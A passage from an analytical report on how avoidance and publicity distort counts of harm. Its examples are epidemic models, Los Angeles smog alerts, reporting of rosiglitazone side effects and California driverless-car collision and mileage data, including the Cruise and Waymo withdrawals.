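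Nobody knows the true R0 in these places, so the gaps alone do not show which model is wrong. Pant and colleagues therefore generated artificial death data from a behavioural model whose R0 and final size they had set, using values based on Massachusetts, and added some random noise. They then fitted both kinds of model to the data. The constant model underestimated R0 and overestimated the final size, and both errors were larger when the simulated population was more sensitive to deaths. The behavioural model recovered the correct values, as expected, because it had produced the data. The test shows that an unmodelled response to deaths is enough to cause both errors, but not that people in the 20 locations responded in this way.

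### Why the two errors arise together

The constant model underestimates R0 for the same reason as in Mexico. It has to fit one transmission rate to the whole outbreak, while the behavioural models can start with a higher rate because caution lowers it later.

The constant model overestimates the final size of the outbreak because its infections fall only after the population reaches herd immunity. If deaths peak because people have become careful, the model can reproduce that peak only by having many people already infected. It can still match the death curve, because the fitting procedure estimates the death rate separately for each model and can offset the extra infections with a lower risk of death per infection.

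A lower R0 would, by itself, make the final epidemic smaller, so the second error doesn't follow automatically from the first. Pant and colleagues prove a related result for models with the same R0. If behaviour can only reduce transmission, the final size equation becomes an inequality:

**−ln(1 − A) ≤ R0 × A**

This holds only if A is no larger than the final size in the constant model. The constant model therefore never projects a smaller epidemic than a behavioural model with the same R0. But the models fitted to the 20 locations had different R0 values, so the proof does not cover them. The paper calls the pair of errors "an inevitable mathematical consequence" of ignoring behaviour, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. The artificial data are better evidence that the two errors occur together.

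The size of the second error is also uncertain, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that constant models err upwards. The 2.96-point gap compares two models' projections with each other, not with measured infections. The procedure allowed no R0 below 1.2, and at that value a constant model already projects that about 31% of the population will be infected. The gap never exceeded 7.87 points, so the mixed model must also have projected that more than a fifth of people in every location would catch the virus before the outbreak ended.

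### How far the American result extends

Pant and colleagues arrived at the 20 locations by excluding 31 from a list of all 50 states and the District of Columbia. They dropped places with few deaths, places where deaths peaked too close to the end of the period, and places where deaths in the final two weeks still averaged more than 40% of the peak. They also dropped Colorado because of a reporting error. These rules make the fits more reliable, but the 40% rule removes places where deaths reached a plateau, which is what the models in the previous section predict when people respond to current deaths. The results therefore provide little evidence about those places. However, an earlier version of the study included 30 locations and found the same pair of errors, so the pattern does not seem to depend on the final choice of 20.

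In two locations, the data favoured the constant model over the mixed one, by about 2 to 1 in Iowa and about 50 to 1 in New York. New York had one of the earliest and worst outbreaks in the country, strict public health measures and well-documented changes in behaviour. Yet its deaths rose and fell almost symmetrically, as they would in a model where nobody reacts. A symmetrical curve is therefore poor evidence that people carried on as normal. Pant and colleagues acknowledge that a sharp fall in deaths could reflect either a weak response or one so fast that it quickly suppressed transmission.

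The assumption that people respond to deaths may also be wrong for the first wave. Ward, Deardon and Schmidt (2026), in *Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections*, fitted models in which people can react to reported cases as well as deaths. They attributed roughly 90% of the response to cases in the first waves in Miami and Montréal, but almost all of it to deaths in Miami's second wave. If people's attention shifts like this, a model that fits one wave well may predict the next one poorly.

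### Telling a less contagious virus from a more careful population

In the American study, researchers inferred behaviour from the same death curve they were trying to explain. Caley, Philp and McCracken (2007) had used similar reasoning earlier in *Quantifying social distancing arising from pandemic influenza*. From Sydney's epidemic curve in 1918 and 1919, they concluded that people had cut their infectious contacts by up to 38%, enough to explain the city's several waves of flu. They estimated R0 at about 1.8.

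This approach is difficult because different combinations of virus and response can produce nearly the same curve. *Bayesian calibration of adaptive-behavior SIR models for multi-wave COVID-19 incidence* (2026) reports this problem in case counts from New York City. A more contagious virus fitted about as well as a less contagious one if people began to react at a lower level of infection. (By the plateau formula with k = 2, an R0 of 3 with a reaction level of 50 deaths a day and an R0 of 5 with a level of 35 lead to the same plateau.) Changes in testing or in how readily people sought care could also distort the estimates, because they could affect case counts in the same way as changes in transmission or behaviour.

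Incomplete reporting is less of a problem if it is stable. Ward and colleagues simulated 150 outbreaks in which health officials detected only a quarter of infections. Leaving the undetected infections out of the models barely affected estimates of the reproduction number (how many people each case infects), but leaving out behaviour made the estimates badly wrong. Models without a behavioural response put the number at about 1 throughout, and when the researchers ran those fitted models forward, fewer than ten people caught the virus on average. A constant reported share does little harm here because it cancels out, as it does when analysts compare incident counts over time. The simulations did not test a reported share that changes while people are reacting, which is what stimulated reporting would produce.

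Data on people's behaviour can help separate how contagious a virus is from how people respond to it. Urmi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Population-level Changes in Human Behavior during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, analysed 431,211 American survey responses from April 2020 to June 2022. Preventive behaviour declined gradually, but it increased when COVID-19 deaths were high. This supports the link between deaths and caution without relying on the shape of an epidemic curve, but it does not alone give a value for R0. To estimate R0, *Bayesian calibration of adaptive-behavior SIR models for multi-wave COVID-19 incidence* recommends fitting case counts together with surveys of precautions, mobility data, testing rates or antibody studies. The model is then less able to explain the same case counts by assuming both a more contagious virus and a more careful population.

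## Smog alerts and drug warnings: how publicity changes exposure and reporting

Smog and drug side effects don't spread from person to person. This makes a warning's effect on the people who hear it easier to isolate than in an epidemic, where people who stay at home also protect others. Studies of smog in Los Angeles mainly show people avoiding a hazard. In 2007, a scare over a diabetes drug led patients to stop taking it, which reduced the number of side effects reported, but it also made doctors more likely to report side effects, which increased the number.

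### Finding avoidance at the alert threshold

Ground-level ozone, a major component of smog, forms when sunlight and heat act on exhaust fumes and other emissions. It irritates the airways and can set off asthma attacks. It breaks down quickly indoors, so people can avoid much of the harm by staying inside. In the 1990s, Southern California's air quality agency forecast ozone levels a day ahead. If the forecast for an area reached 0.20 parts per million, radio and television announced a smog alert. The alert advised children, the elderly and other vulnerable people to stay indoors, and everyone else to avoid hard exercise outside.

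Ozone is highest on hot, sunny days, when more people want to go out, so comparing smoggy days with clear ones would not show whether people heeded smog alerts. Attendance at the Los Angeles Zoo generally rose with the ozone forecast until it reached the alert level. In *Information, Avoidance Behavior, and Health*, Neidell (2008) therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. Days with forecasts of 0.19 and 0.20 ppm have much the same weather, but only a forecast of 0.20 triggers an alert. If attendance drops suddenly between those two values, the alert is the likely cause.

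Poor forecasting helped the method, because if meteorologists could not predict which days ozone would reach 0.20 ppm, visitors probably couldn't either. The agency issued 104 alerts for the zoo's area between 1989 and 1997, but ozone reached that level on only 19 of those days. It also reached that level on 35 days without an alert.

A smog alert reduced attendance at the zoo by 12% to 15%, depending on how Neidell modelled the forecast. The drop at Griffith Park Observatory was 3% to 6%, and the lower figure was too small to distinguish from chance. The observatory stays open until ten at night, when there is less ozone to avoid. Zoo visits by children and by people aged 62 and over fell by 19% to 24%, so the groups the alerts singled out responded most.

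Neidell also checked for drops where there should have been none. Attendance did not fall at an invented threshold of 0.11 ppm or at baseball games, where spectators sit still and usually watch in the evening. Carbon monoxide, most of which comes from cars, did not drop at the alert threshold either, so the fall in attendance was probably not just a result of people driving less to avoid adding to the smog. This is strong evidence that alerts kept people away from these two attractions, but weaker evidence that they reduced total time outdoors, since a family that skips the zoo might spend the afternoon in the garden.

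### How avoidance hid the effect on children

Neidell then compared daily asthma admissions across the region with ozone levels on the same day and the four days before. One version of the analysis included the alerts and published forecasts, and the other left them out. The table gives the estimated rise in admissions for a 0.01 ppm increase in average ozone over the five days.

| Age | Ignoring warnings | Allowing for warnings |
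|---|---|---|
| 5 to 19 | 1.09% | 2.88% |
| 20 to 64 | 1.84% | 2.08% |
| 65 and over | 1.91% | 2.66% |

When Neidell ignored the smog alerts, children seemed the least sensitive to ozone. After he accounted for the alerts, they were the most sensitive, with an estimate 2.6 times as large. The estimate for the elderly rose by about 40%, although the statistical evidence for that change is weaker, and the estimate for other adults did not change significantly. This fits the attendance figures. Families took the most care to protect children, who were most at risk, so ignoring the alerts understated ozone's effect most for them.

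The same pattern appears in a plot of children's admissions against the previous day's ozone. Over all days, admissions level off once ozone passes about 0.1 ppm, but on days without an alert they keep rising in a straight line. An analyst who saw only the curve for all days might conclude that ozone above that level does children little further harm. Accounting for alerts also raises Neidell's estimate of how much a 0.01 ppm cut in ozone would save in children's hospital bills, from about $158,000 a season to $418,000.

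Avoidance is concentrated on the worst days, so even a modest change in behaviour can hide much of the increase in harm that the analyst is trying to measure. Ozone averaged 0.149 ppm on alert days, 82% higher than the average of 0.082 ppm over all days. If harm is proportional to ozone multiplied by time outdoors, and children spend 24% less time outdoors on alert days, in line with the largest drop at the zoo, then harm rises by only 38% (1.82 × 0.76 ≈ 1.38). The reduction in time outdoors therefore hides more than half of the increase.

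The figure of 2.6 is imprecise because the size of the correction depends on how many earlier days of ozone the analysis includes. Allowing for warnings makes no difference to the estimate for children when the analysis includes only the same day's ozone, raises it by 36% with one earlier day, and roughly triples it with six. Including earlier days makes sense because asthma takes time to flare up, and Neidell chose four because previous research had found effects up to four days after exposure.

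Other studies found a bias in the same direction. *Ozone Alerts and Asthma Exacerbations* found that, in Dallas-Fort Worth between 2000 and 2008, models that left out ozone alerts understated the link between ozone and asthma hospitalisations by 40%. On the same measure, Neidell's models without warnings understated it by 62% for children and 28% for the elderly.

Moretti and Neidell (2011), in *Pollution, Health, and Avoidance Behavior*, used the number of ships entering and leaving the ports of Los Angeles to estimate how ozone affects health. Ships add to local ozone, and their schedules have little to do with anyone's health. Few people plan their time outdoors around port traffic, so the ozone that ships cause should be harder to avoid. The estimates based on ship traffic were significantly larger than those from an ordinary regression, as Moretti and Neidell expected if avoidance was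 hiding harm. Some of the gap could come from measurement error, since monitors only roughly record what each person breathes, and that error also lowers ordinary estimates.

They put the hospital costs of ozone in Los Angeles at $44 million or more a year, counting only respiratory illness, and the cost of avoiding it at $11 million or more. A count of hospital admissions leaves out that second cost. If people give up things they enjoy to stay safe, fewer of them end up in hospital, but they are still worse off because of the hazard.

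Southern California had a long history of smog and unusually prominent warnings, so people elsewhere may react less. But after China's government introduced real-time pollution monitoring city by city in 2013 and 2014, people there changed their shopping and online searches when pollution was high, according to researchers writing on VoxChina.

### When alerts come on consecutive days

Graff Zivin and Neidell (2008), in *Days of Haze*, studied smog alerts in Southern California and found that people's response faded when alerts were issued on consecutive days. They attribute this to the burden of changing plans. People can put off a trip to the zoo until tomorrow but may not want to put it off again, keeping children indoors gets harder after several days, and a tourist who is about to fly home has no later day to choose.

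If people stay in on the first day and go out on the second, asthma admissions could rise even though the air is no worse. The fatigue that Weitz and colleagues added to their epidemic model has a similar effect, but over months instead of days. Trends in harm can therefore misrepresent trends in the hazard, both when awareness leads people to withdraw and when they later return.

### Rosiglitazone: fewer patients and more reports

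Asthma admissions suit this research because hospitals record severe attacks with or without a warning. Neidell considered that an alert might make hospitals more willing to admit patients, and included separate terms for alerts partly for that reason. Drug side effects are different because most regulators rely on voluntary reports. Doctors, patients and companies report "adverse events", which are harms that follow treatment, whether or not the drug caused them. Publicity can change how likely they are to report, as well as how many people take the drug.

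Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. More than six million people worldwide were taking it when the *New England Journal of Medicine* published an analysis of 42 trials on 21 May 2007. Patients who received the drug had 43% higher odds of a heart attack than those who received a placebo or another treatment (95% confidence interval: 3% to 98%).

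Side-effect reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, tripled in the month after the study was published, according to Marchione's *Side effect reports triple after diabetes drug study*. The Associated Press obtained the figures, which covered the 35 days after publication, through a freedom of information request. Several experts thought doctors had not previously reported heart attacks in their diabetic patients because they had not suspected the drug.

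Meanwhile, many American doctors stopped prescribing Avandia, particularly to new patients. Pharmafile's *Avandia safety scare costs GSK $200m* (2007) reported a 22% fall in the drug's sales in the second quarter. If use fell by the same proportion while reports tripled, then reports per patient rose to about 3.8 times their old level (3 ÷ 0.78). Sales are only a rough guide to use, and seven weeks of that quarter came before the analysis. But the drug itself had not changed in that month, so most of the increase must have come from people reporting a larger share of harms, including heart attacks that had happened earlier.

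The link between rosiglitazone and heart attacks appeared in the FDA's data before the publicity. *Cardiovascular, ocular and bone adverse reactions associated with thiazolidinediones* (2012) searched reports from 2005 to 2008 for signs of harm from rosiglitazone and a related drug. It used the reporting odds ratio, which compares how often a harm appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about others. A ratio above 1 means the harm is unusually common in reports about that drug. For heart attacks, the two drugs together had a ratio of 3.1 in the first three months of 2005, more than two years before the scare. A raw count would have given less warning, since diabetics often have heart attacks anyway.

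Even so, a surge in reports is weak evidence of how dangerous a drug is. In November 2013, the FDA concluded from a large trial and other data that rosiglitazone did not differ significantly from older diabetes drugs in the risk of death or major cardiovascular harm, apart from a known risk of heart failure. The agency removed its most prominent warning about heart attacks. People with diabetes have about twice the usual risk of vascular disease, so newly suspicious doctors would have seen many heart attacks to report whether or not rosiglitazone caused them.

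### What happened to use and reports in Canada

Canadian data cover a longer period and include the number of patients. Rawson and Ross Terres (2013), in *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*, used pharmacy records to estimate how many people were taking rosiglitazone each month. Use rose 63% between April 2004 and its peak in May 2007, then fell to 26% below the peak by October 2007 and 70% below it by the end of 2010. Regulators restricted the drug during these years, so publicity was not the only reason for the decline.

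Iczkovitz, Dhalla and Ross Terres (2015), in *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*, extended the data to December 2012, when only 6,349 patients a month were taking the drug, down from 190,840 at the peak. The researchers in both studies worked for GlaxoSmithKline and took reports of harm from the company's database.

That database received 1,037 Canadian reports (about 13 a month) between April 2004 and the end of 2010, but only 32 (about 1.3 a month) in the next two years. The rates per patient are quite different from these monthly counts, which fell by roughly 90% and, taken alone, might suggest that the drug's problems had nearly gone away.

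| Monthly reports per 100,000 patients | Apr 2004 to Oct 2007 | Nov 2007 to Dec 2010 | Jan 2011 to Dec 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adverse events | 13.1 | 5.6 | 10.8 |
| Serious adverse events | 5.9 | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| Heart-related adverse events | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

There were almost twice as many reports per patient in 2011 and 2012 as in the previous period, and more than twice as many reports of heart problems per patient. However, 32 reports are too few to show a real increase. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of 10.8 runs from 2.0 to 59.2. It is safer to conclude that the collapse in use can account for most of the fall in reports, even if the drug became no less harmful.

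The fall in the rate after October 2007 is harder to explain. It may be partly because the first period includes the five months after the heart-risk analysis, when publicity probably brought in extra reports. Doctors may also have stopped reporting an effect that was by then well known.

The rate could have moved in either direction, depending on which patients stopped taking rosiglitazone. The FDA had advised American doctors to reconsider the drug for patients at the highest risk of heart problems. If Canadian doctors did the same, the remaining patients would have been at lower risk of heart problems on average. But use fell least among patients who took rosiglitazone with at least two other diabetes treatments. It had fallen by 65% in this group by the end of 2010, compared with 80% among those who took rosiglitazone alone. Rawson and Ross Terres point out that patients on several drugs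 tend to have more advanced diabetes and may have had trouble finding a replacement. If so, the patients still taking rosiglitazone would have been sicker on average.

### Stimulated reporting across many drugs

Rosiglitazone was an extraordinary scandal, so it may not show what warnings usually do. Drug-safety researchers also call stimulated reporting "notoriety bias", and the clearest examples tend to involve harms that few people had previously connected with a drug. France's national database had no reports linking pergolide, a drug for Parkinson's disease, to heart-valve disease before a safety alert about the drug, and it received 63 afterwards. Five of those cases had occurred before the alert, so doctors were going back to earlier cases and linking them to the drug.

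Publicity can also produce reports about related drugs, or about a drug that nobody takes any more. After the cholesterol drug cerivastatin left the market in 2001 because it could cause severe muscle breakdown, the French database received about 280 reports about it. Reports of the same harm from other drugs of its type rose from 25 to 63. Exposure to cerivastatin had dropped to zero, but people were still reporting earlier harm. A count by date of report can therefore stay high well after the harm has stopped.

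In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) note that earlier studies of this kind mostly looked at one drug or a small group of drugs. They therefore examined FDA alerts for 100 drugs. For the 43 drugs with a long enough history, they also added a sham alert date five quarters before the real one, to see how much reports would have changed anyway. The table gives the median change in reports after each kind of alert. The last two rows use 61 pairs of a drug and a harm named in an alert.

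| Reports compared | Real alert | Sham alert |
|---|---|---|
| All harms, six months before and after | +1% | +9% |
| All harms, one year before and after | +5% | +30% |
| Harm named in the alert, six months before and after | −3% | 0% |
| Harm named in the alert, one year before and after | −4.8% | +59.3% |

Reports rose by at least half in the six months after seven of the 43 real alerts and after seven of the 43 sham ones. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that a few alerts had clearly stimulated reports but most had not. The only statistically significant difference in the table, in the last row, is that reports grew less after real alerts than after sham ones, whereas stimulated reporting would have made them grow more.

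This does not prove that alerts have no effect on reporting, because Hoffman and colleagues had no data on how many people were taking each drug. If an alert made use fall by 30% and made each harm 43% more likely to be reported, the number of reports would stay about the same, since 0.7 × 1.43 is about 1, and the study would find no effect.

The sham alerts are also an awkward comparison because they come five quarters before the real ones, which makes the year after a sham alert the year before the real alert. If a rise in reports prompted the FDA to act, that rise would appear as growth after the sham alert and make the period after the real alert look flat.

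The study also left out the quarter in which the FDA issued each alert. The rosiglitazone surge began on 21 May and the Associated Press data ended in late June, so that whole documented spike would have fallen in the missing quarter. Reports from English doctors and patients about the antidepressant paroxetine also peaked only briefly after bad publicity. A method that skips the first weeks can miss the kind of stimulated reporting that matters most to someone watching a count from month to month. Hoffman and colleagues did not measure media coverage, so they could not separate alerts that made the news from those that few people noticed. AdverseEvents, Inc., which funded the study, also employed four of its five authors.

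*US Food and Drug Administration Safety Advisories and Reporting* accounted better for changes in use. For 16 FDA warnings from 2010 to 2015, it calculated what share of each drug's reports mentioned the harm in the warning, and compared the two years before the warning with the year after. If half the patients stop taking a drug, reports of all its side effects should fall by about half, but the share that mention one particular harm should stay the same. The method fails if the patients who stop are unusually prone to that harm.

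The study could assess 14 of the 16 warnings. The named harm became significantly more prominent after seven of them, and its odds at least doubled after four. It did not become significantly less prominent after any. The paper fairly describes this as no consistent pattern, but all the significant changes were in the direction we would expect if warnings stimulate reporting. The alert quarter was missing here too, so the study would not have detected brief surges.

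One of the two warnings it could not assess concerned varenicline, a drug that helps people quit smoking. In one quarter before the warning, the FDA had received 26,000 reports of older events that had not reached its database properly. So a count can jump without any change in danger, use or public attention.

*Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database* found that reports rose for 11 drugs after a safety alert or label change and fell or stayed level for 20. The average change was not statistically significant, and the paper concluded that notoriety bias does not exist in the FDA's database. The evidence does not support so broad a conclusion, because an average near zero could hide large increases for a few drugs, and a count of reports can miss a rise in the reporting rate if fewer people are taking the drug.

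These studies suggest that routine warnings often have little effect on reporting over the following year, but a warning can have a large effect if it concerns an unfamiliar harm or becomes a major news story. AI incidents that change public behaviour are more likely to resemble the rosiglitazone scandal than an obscure change to a drug label.

*Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) describes a public dashboard, launched by the FDA in March 2026, that gives doctors and researchers access to adverse event reports in nearly real time. But the underlying database still has no reliable figure for how many people take each drug, according to *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a study of antidepressants in young people.

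### Why the same warning can raise a count and then lower it

Whether avoidance or increased reporting affects a count more depends partly on how many harms went unreported before the warning. If hospitals already record 95% of severe asthma attacks, better reporting can raise the count by only about 5%, and a fall in exposure will usually outweigh it. If doctors report 5% of a drug's harms, the reported share could in principle rise twentyfold. AI incident databases are closer to the second case because they rely on news, so greater scrutiny from courts or journalists could easily outweigh a moderate drop in use.

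Publicity can change reporting much faster than it changes use. American doctors reported many more harms from rosiglitazone within 35 days, whereas Canadian patients took more than five years to abandon it almost completely. A count can therefore climb sharply while people are starting to stop using the drug and fall long after the news has faded. If someone compared the peak with a later year, much of the steep apparent improvement would come from the end of the reporting surge and the loss of users. Diabetics usually need a doctor's help to change treatment, which slows them down, but someone worried about a chatbot can stop using it the same day. Exposure and reporting might then change at almost the same time, and a flat count could hide large changes in both.

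## Driverless cars in California: incidents with a mileage record

Driverless cars in California are the best-measured case of AI harm, because companies that test them must report collisions and miles to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions* gave companies with a testing permit ten days to report any collision that damaged property or hurt someone. They also had to report each year how far their cars had driven themselves. A collision enters this record whether or not a journalist hears of it, so publicity should affect the share of collisions that get reported much less than it does in a database built from news.

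The state's record therefore makes it possible to check whether a news-based count moves with the official one, and what happens to both counts when a publicised failure takes cars off the road. This happened to the General Motors company Cruise in 2023 and, in part, to its rival Waymo in 2026.

### The news-based count against the official one

In April 2026, Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database's entries on autonomous vehicles with collision reports to the DMV from January 2019 onwards. The database had at most four incidents a month, while the DMV received as many as 22 reports. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, which means that one accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Slow news coverage doesn't explain the mismatch, because even the best alignment, a two-month shift, raised the correlation to only 0.199, which was not statistically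 significant.

The researchers also sorted the months of each series into six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on how high the count was and whether it was rising. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was therefore (15.3 − 9.7)/(100 − 9.7), or 0.062.

That figure makes the database look slightly worse than it should. One of the six phases is for months with no incidents, and it includes 46 of the database's 85 months. The DMV series had no such months, so the two could have agreed in at most 39 months, or 46% of the total, and they agreed in 13.

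The paper describes January 2019 to February 2025 as 85 months, but that period has only 74. A period of 85 months would run to January 2026. The start date is probably right, because the paper places Cruise's suspension in October 2023 at month 57, counting from zero. If the official series runs 11 months past the end of the database series, the comparison may have treated missing months as months without incidents. A correlation of 0.123 would not be significant over either 74 or 85 months, but the paper needs to specify which months it compared.

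A more serious problem is that the two series count different things. The database series includes crashes outside California, Teslas with a human supervising, and an incident involving the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. The DMV series covers only companies with California permits. Some of the mismatch must come from this difference in scope rather than from journalists' choices about which crashes to cover. The comparison shows that these database entries are a poor substitute for the official record, but a fairer test of news coverage would use only driverless cars in California.

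Abraham and colleagues also used an algorithm to find the months in which the average level of each series shifted. It found five shifts in the official series and three in the database. Only two coincided, in February 2021 and November 2024. The other official shifts, in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023, did not appear in the database. The researchers think the pandemic and Cruise's suspension are the likely causes, but the suspension came two months after the August 2023 shift. That August, the DMV halved the number of driverless cars Cruise could run in San Francisco after one hit a fire engine, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023). When the researchers ran the algorithm on Cruise's collisions alone, it found a shift in October 2023, the month of the suspension.

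### Which miles the state counts

Abraham and colleagues estimated a failure rate by dividing the database's incidents by the miles that companies had reported to the DMV. Between December 2020 and November 2024 there were 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. Over those four years the raw count was flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, a total drop of about 1.1. But the p-value was 0.274, so a trend at least that strong would appear about 27% of the time even if the rate had not been changing.

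The researchers suggest that an increase in driving, rather than in danger, explains the incidents in the database. The mileage figures support this less than one might expect.

| Year to 30 November | Autonomous test miles in California |
|---|---|
| 2021 | about 4.1 million |
| 2022 | about 5.8 million |
| 2023 | 9.07 million |
| 2024 | 4.50 million |
| 2025 | over 9 million |

The 2023 figure comes from The Robot Report, which also gives the growth since 2022. The next two figures come from the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) and *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The 2021 figure is the four-year total from Abraham and colleagues minus the other years' mileage. Mileage more than doubled and then halved, ending the four years only about a tenth higher than it began.

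These miles do not include all driverless driving, because the annual reports cover only testing permits. Companies that carry paying passengers need a deployment permit, which did not require them to file these reports. It did not require crash reports to the DMV either, according to SFMTA's *Summary of Regulatory Authority Over Automated Driving in California* (2023), a fact sheet from San Francisco's transport agency. So when a company moved its cars from testing to commercial service, their miles no longer appeared in the annual reports. In August 2023, California allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, and some of the drop in 2024 may reflect that change of permit. A great many miles could be missing, since the national estimate by Mengesha and colleagues for 2025 is about 20 times California's test mileage for that year.

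This gap makes the rate too high, probably by more in later years. A crash during a paid ride can still make the news and be counted, but the miles of that ride are not. The true rate may therefore have fallen faster than the paper's estimate. Including incidents from other states also makes the rate too high. The figure of 1.67 is too rough to compare with the rate for human drivers, or for the same cars a few years later.

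California has since closed most of the gap. Rules adopted on 28 April 2026 widen collision reporting and require mileage data (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies with deployment permits must now report their miles every quarter. The DMV also dropped its reports of "disengagements", in which a test driver takes over from the software. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, those reports gave little insight into safety because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. The new data should be better, but they don't continue the old series.

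Where mileage data is missing, Abraham and colleagues suggest that experts could infer from news reports when companies started or stopped driving in a place. The experts would assume that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so changes in the incident count mostly reflect changes in miles driven. That assumption may often be true, but it makes the method useless for detecting masking. If a company's cars got worse while it was cutting its mileage, experts who had assumed a steady failure rate would attribute the whole change in the count to mileage.

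### Cruise withdraws its cars

In early October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but ran the pedestrian over. It then tried to pull over and drove another 20 feet with the pedestrian underneath, as Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*. The DMV accused Cruise of leaving the 20-foot drive out of the video it showed officials, but Cruise said it had shown them everything.

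On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives the grounds, including that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. Within days it also stopped driverless operations in Austin, Houston and Phoenix, although no regulator there had ordered it to. Cruise had 400 cars in San Francisco and 200 in the other three cities.

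Cruise's collision reports to the DMV fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Everyone knew its cars were off the road, so nobody would attribute the fall to better software. The fall is harder to interpret in a statewide total that also includes growing companies, and an analyst who saw only that total might conclude that the whole industry was driving better.

By contrast, the news-based count rose. The AI Incident Database's monthly count was 0.37 standard deviations higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, or about two extra incidents over the half-year. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to a burst of media coverage, which would make it a case of stimulated reporting. But so small a difference could easily be due to chance, and the p-value, adjusted for the number of events they tested, was 0.705. The paper also dates the Cruise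 crash to January 2023 in one of its lists, so some incidents may be in the wrong month.

Uber had withdrawn even faster in 2018, suspending its tests within nine days of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. The database recorded somewhat fewer incidents in the following six months, though this could also be chance. Abraham and colleagues point out that when a company reacts this quickly, comparing the months before and after a crash measures the combined effect of the crash and the withdrawal. They looked at 17 events, including crashes, new regulations and launches, and found no significant change in the database after any of them.

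Recorded test driving in California also fell after Cruise's suspension. Driverless miles fell by 83% in the year to November 2024, from 3.27 million to 0.55 million, while miles with a safety driver fell by 32%. The DMV does not give a reason. Cruise's withdrawal probably explains much of the driverless drop, but nine companies left the testing programme around that time and another 20 permit holders did no testing on public roads.

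### Waymo leaves the freeways

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, withdrew from freeways but not from whole cities. The DMV barred its driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November 2026, after three of them drove into a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame and a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The DMV had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, but the problem continued despite the company's corrective steps.

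California's order applied only in California, but Waymo chose to pause freeway driving in its other markets too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the company had been using freeways: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo's service on ordinary streets continued.

Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted from the incidents, so a count of collisions would not have revealed a problem that the DMV considered an "imminent hazard to public safety". In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo also found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). An average over hundreds of millions of miles reveals little about a rare situation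 such as a closed lane, and a car that enters a work zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to the number of injury crashes.

### Who reduced the exposure

Regulators and operators took the cars off the road in both cases, so the drop in mileage is not evidence that riders stayed away. Once Cruise had stopped its driverless service, nobody could book a ride, so the mileage can't show how many people still wanted one. In Waymo's case, the DMV issued its order on 11 November but the public did not learn of it until 17 November, so news of the order cannot have caused the first six days of lost freeway driving in California. Fortune reported that Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. This makes a large drop in ridership unlikely, although a single weekly figure can't rule out a smaller one.

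Public opinion may still have reduced exposure indirectly, through decisions by a regulator and by Cruise rather than through riders choosing other taxis. KQED reported that the Cruise suspension followed growing public opposition to driverless cars in San Francisco, and Cruise said it was stopping elsewhere to rebuild public trust.

This kind of withdrawal is easier to correct for because it usually has a known date and scope, so an analyst can split the data at that date. If riders instead leave gradually over several months, there may be no public record of when they began leaving or how many left. Deepfakes, which the same paper by Abraham and colleagues examines, have no single operator who could withdraw them.

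When an operator withdraws its product, it also protects people who never chose to use it. The pedestrian under the Cruise taxi was not a customer. If riders had merely stopped booking, the taxis could have kept driving empty, and the danger to pedestrians would have fallen only when the company took cars off the road. An analyst should therefore measure pedestrians' exposure in miles driven rather than in rides.

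### When a mile is no longer the same mile

Dividing crashes by miles corrects for driving less only if the remaining miles are like the earlier ones. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, at least for human drivers, so a fleet that stops using freeways can have a higher overall crash rate without driving any worse.

In this invented example, a company's cars drive three million miles a month on freeways, with one crash per million miles, and seven million on streets, with four crashes per million. The company then stops using freeways. In the second column of the table, the freeway trips disappear. In the third, passengers make the same trips on streets, over the same distance. The crash rate on streets stays the same in both cases.

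| | Before | Freeway trips stop | Freeway trips move to streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway miles | 3 million | 0 | 0 |
| Street miles | 7 million | 7 million | 10 million |
| Crashes | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Crashes per million miles | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

If the trips stop, the count falls by 10% and the rate rises by 29%. The cars would seem to have become safer judging by the count, but more dangerous judging by the rate. Even if the company made its cars 20% safer on streets, the overall rate would be 3.2, slightly higher than before. If the trips move to streets instead, there are more crashes than before the withdrawal, although each freeway crash may do more harm because it happens at a higher speed.

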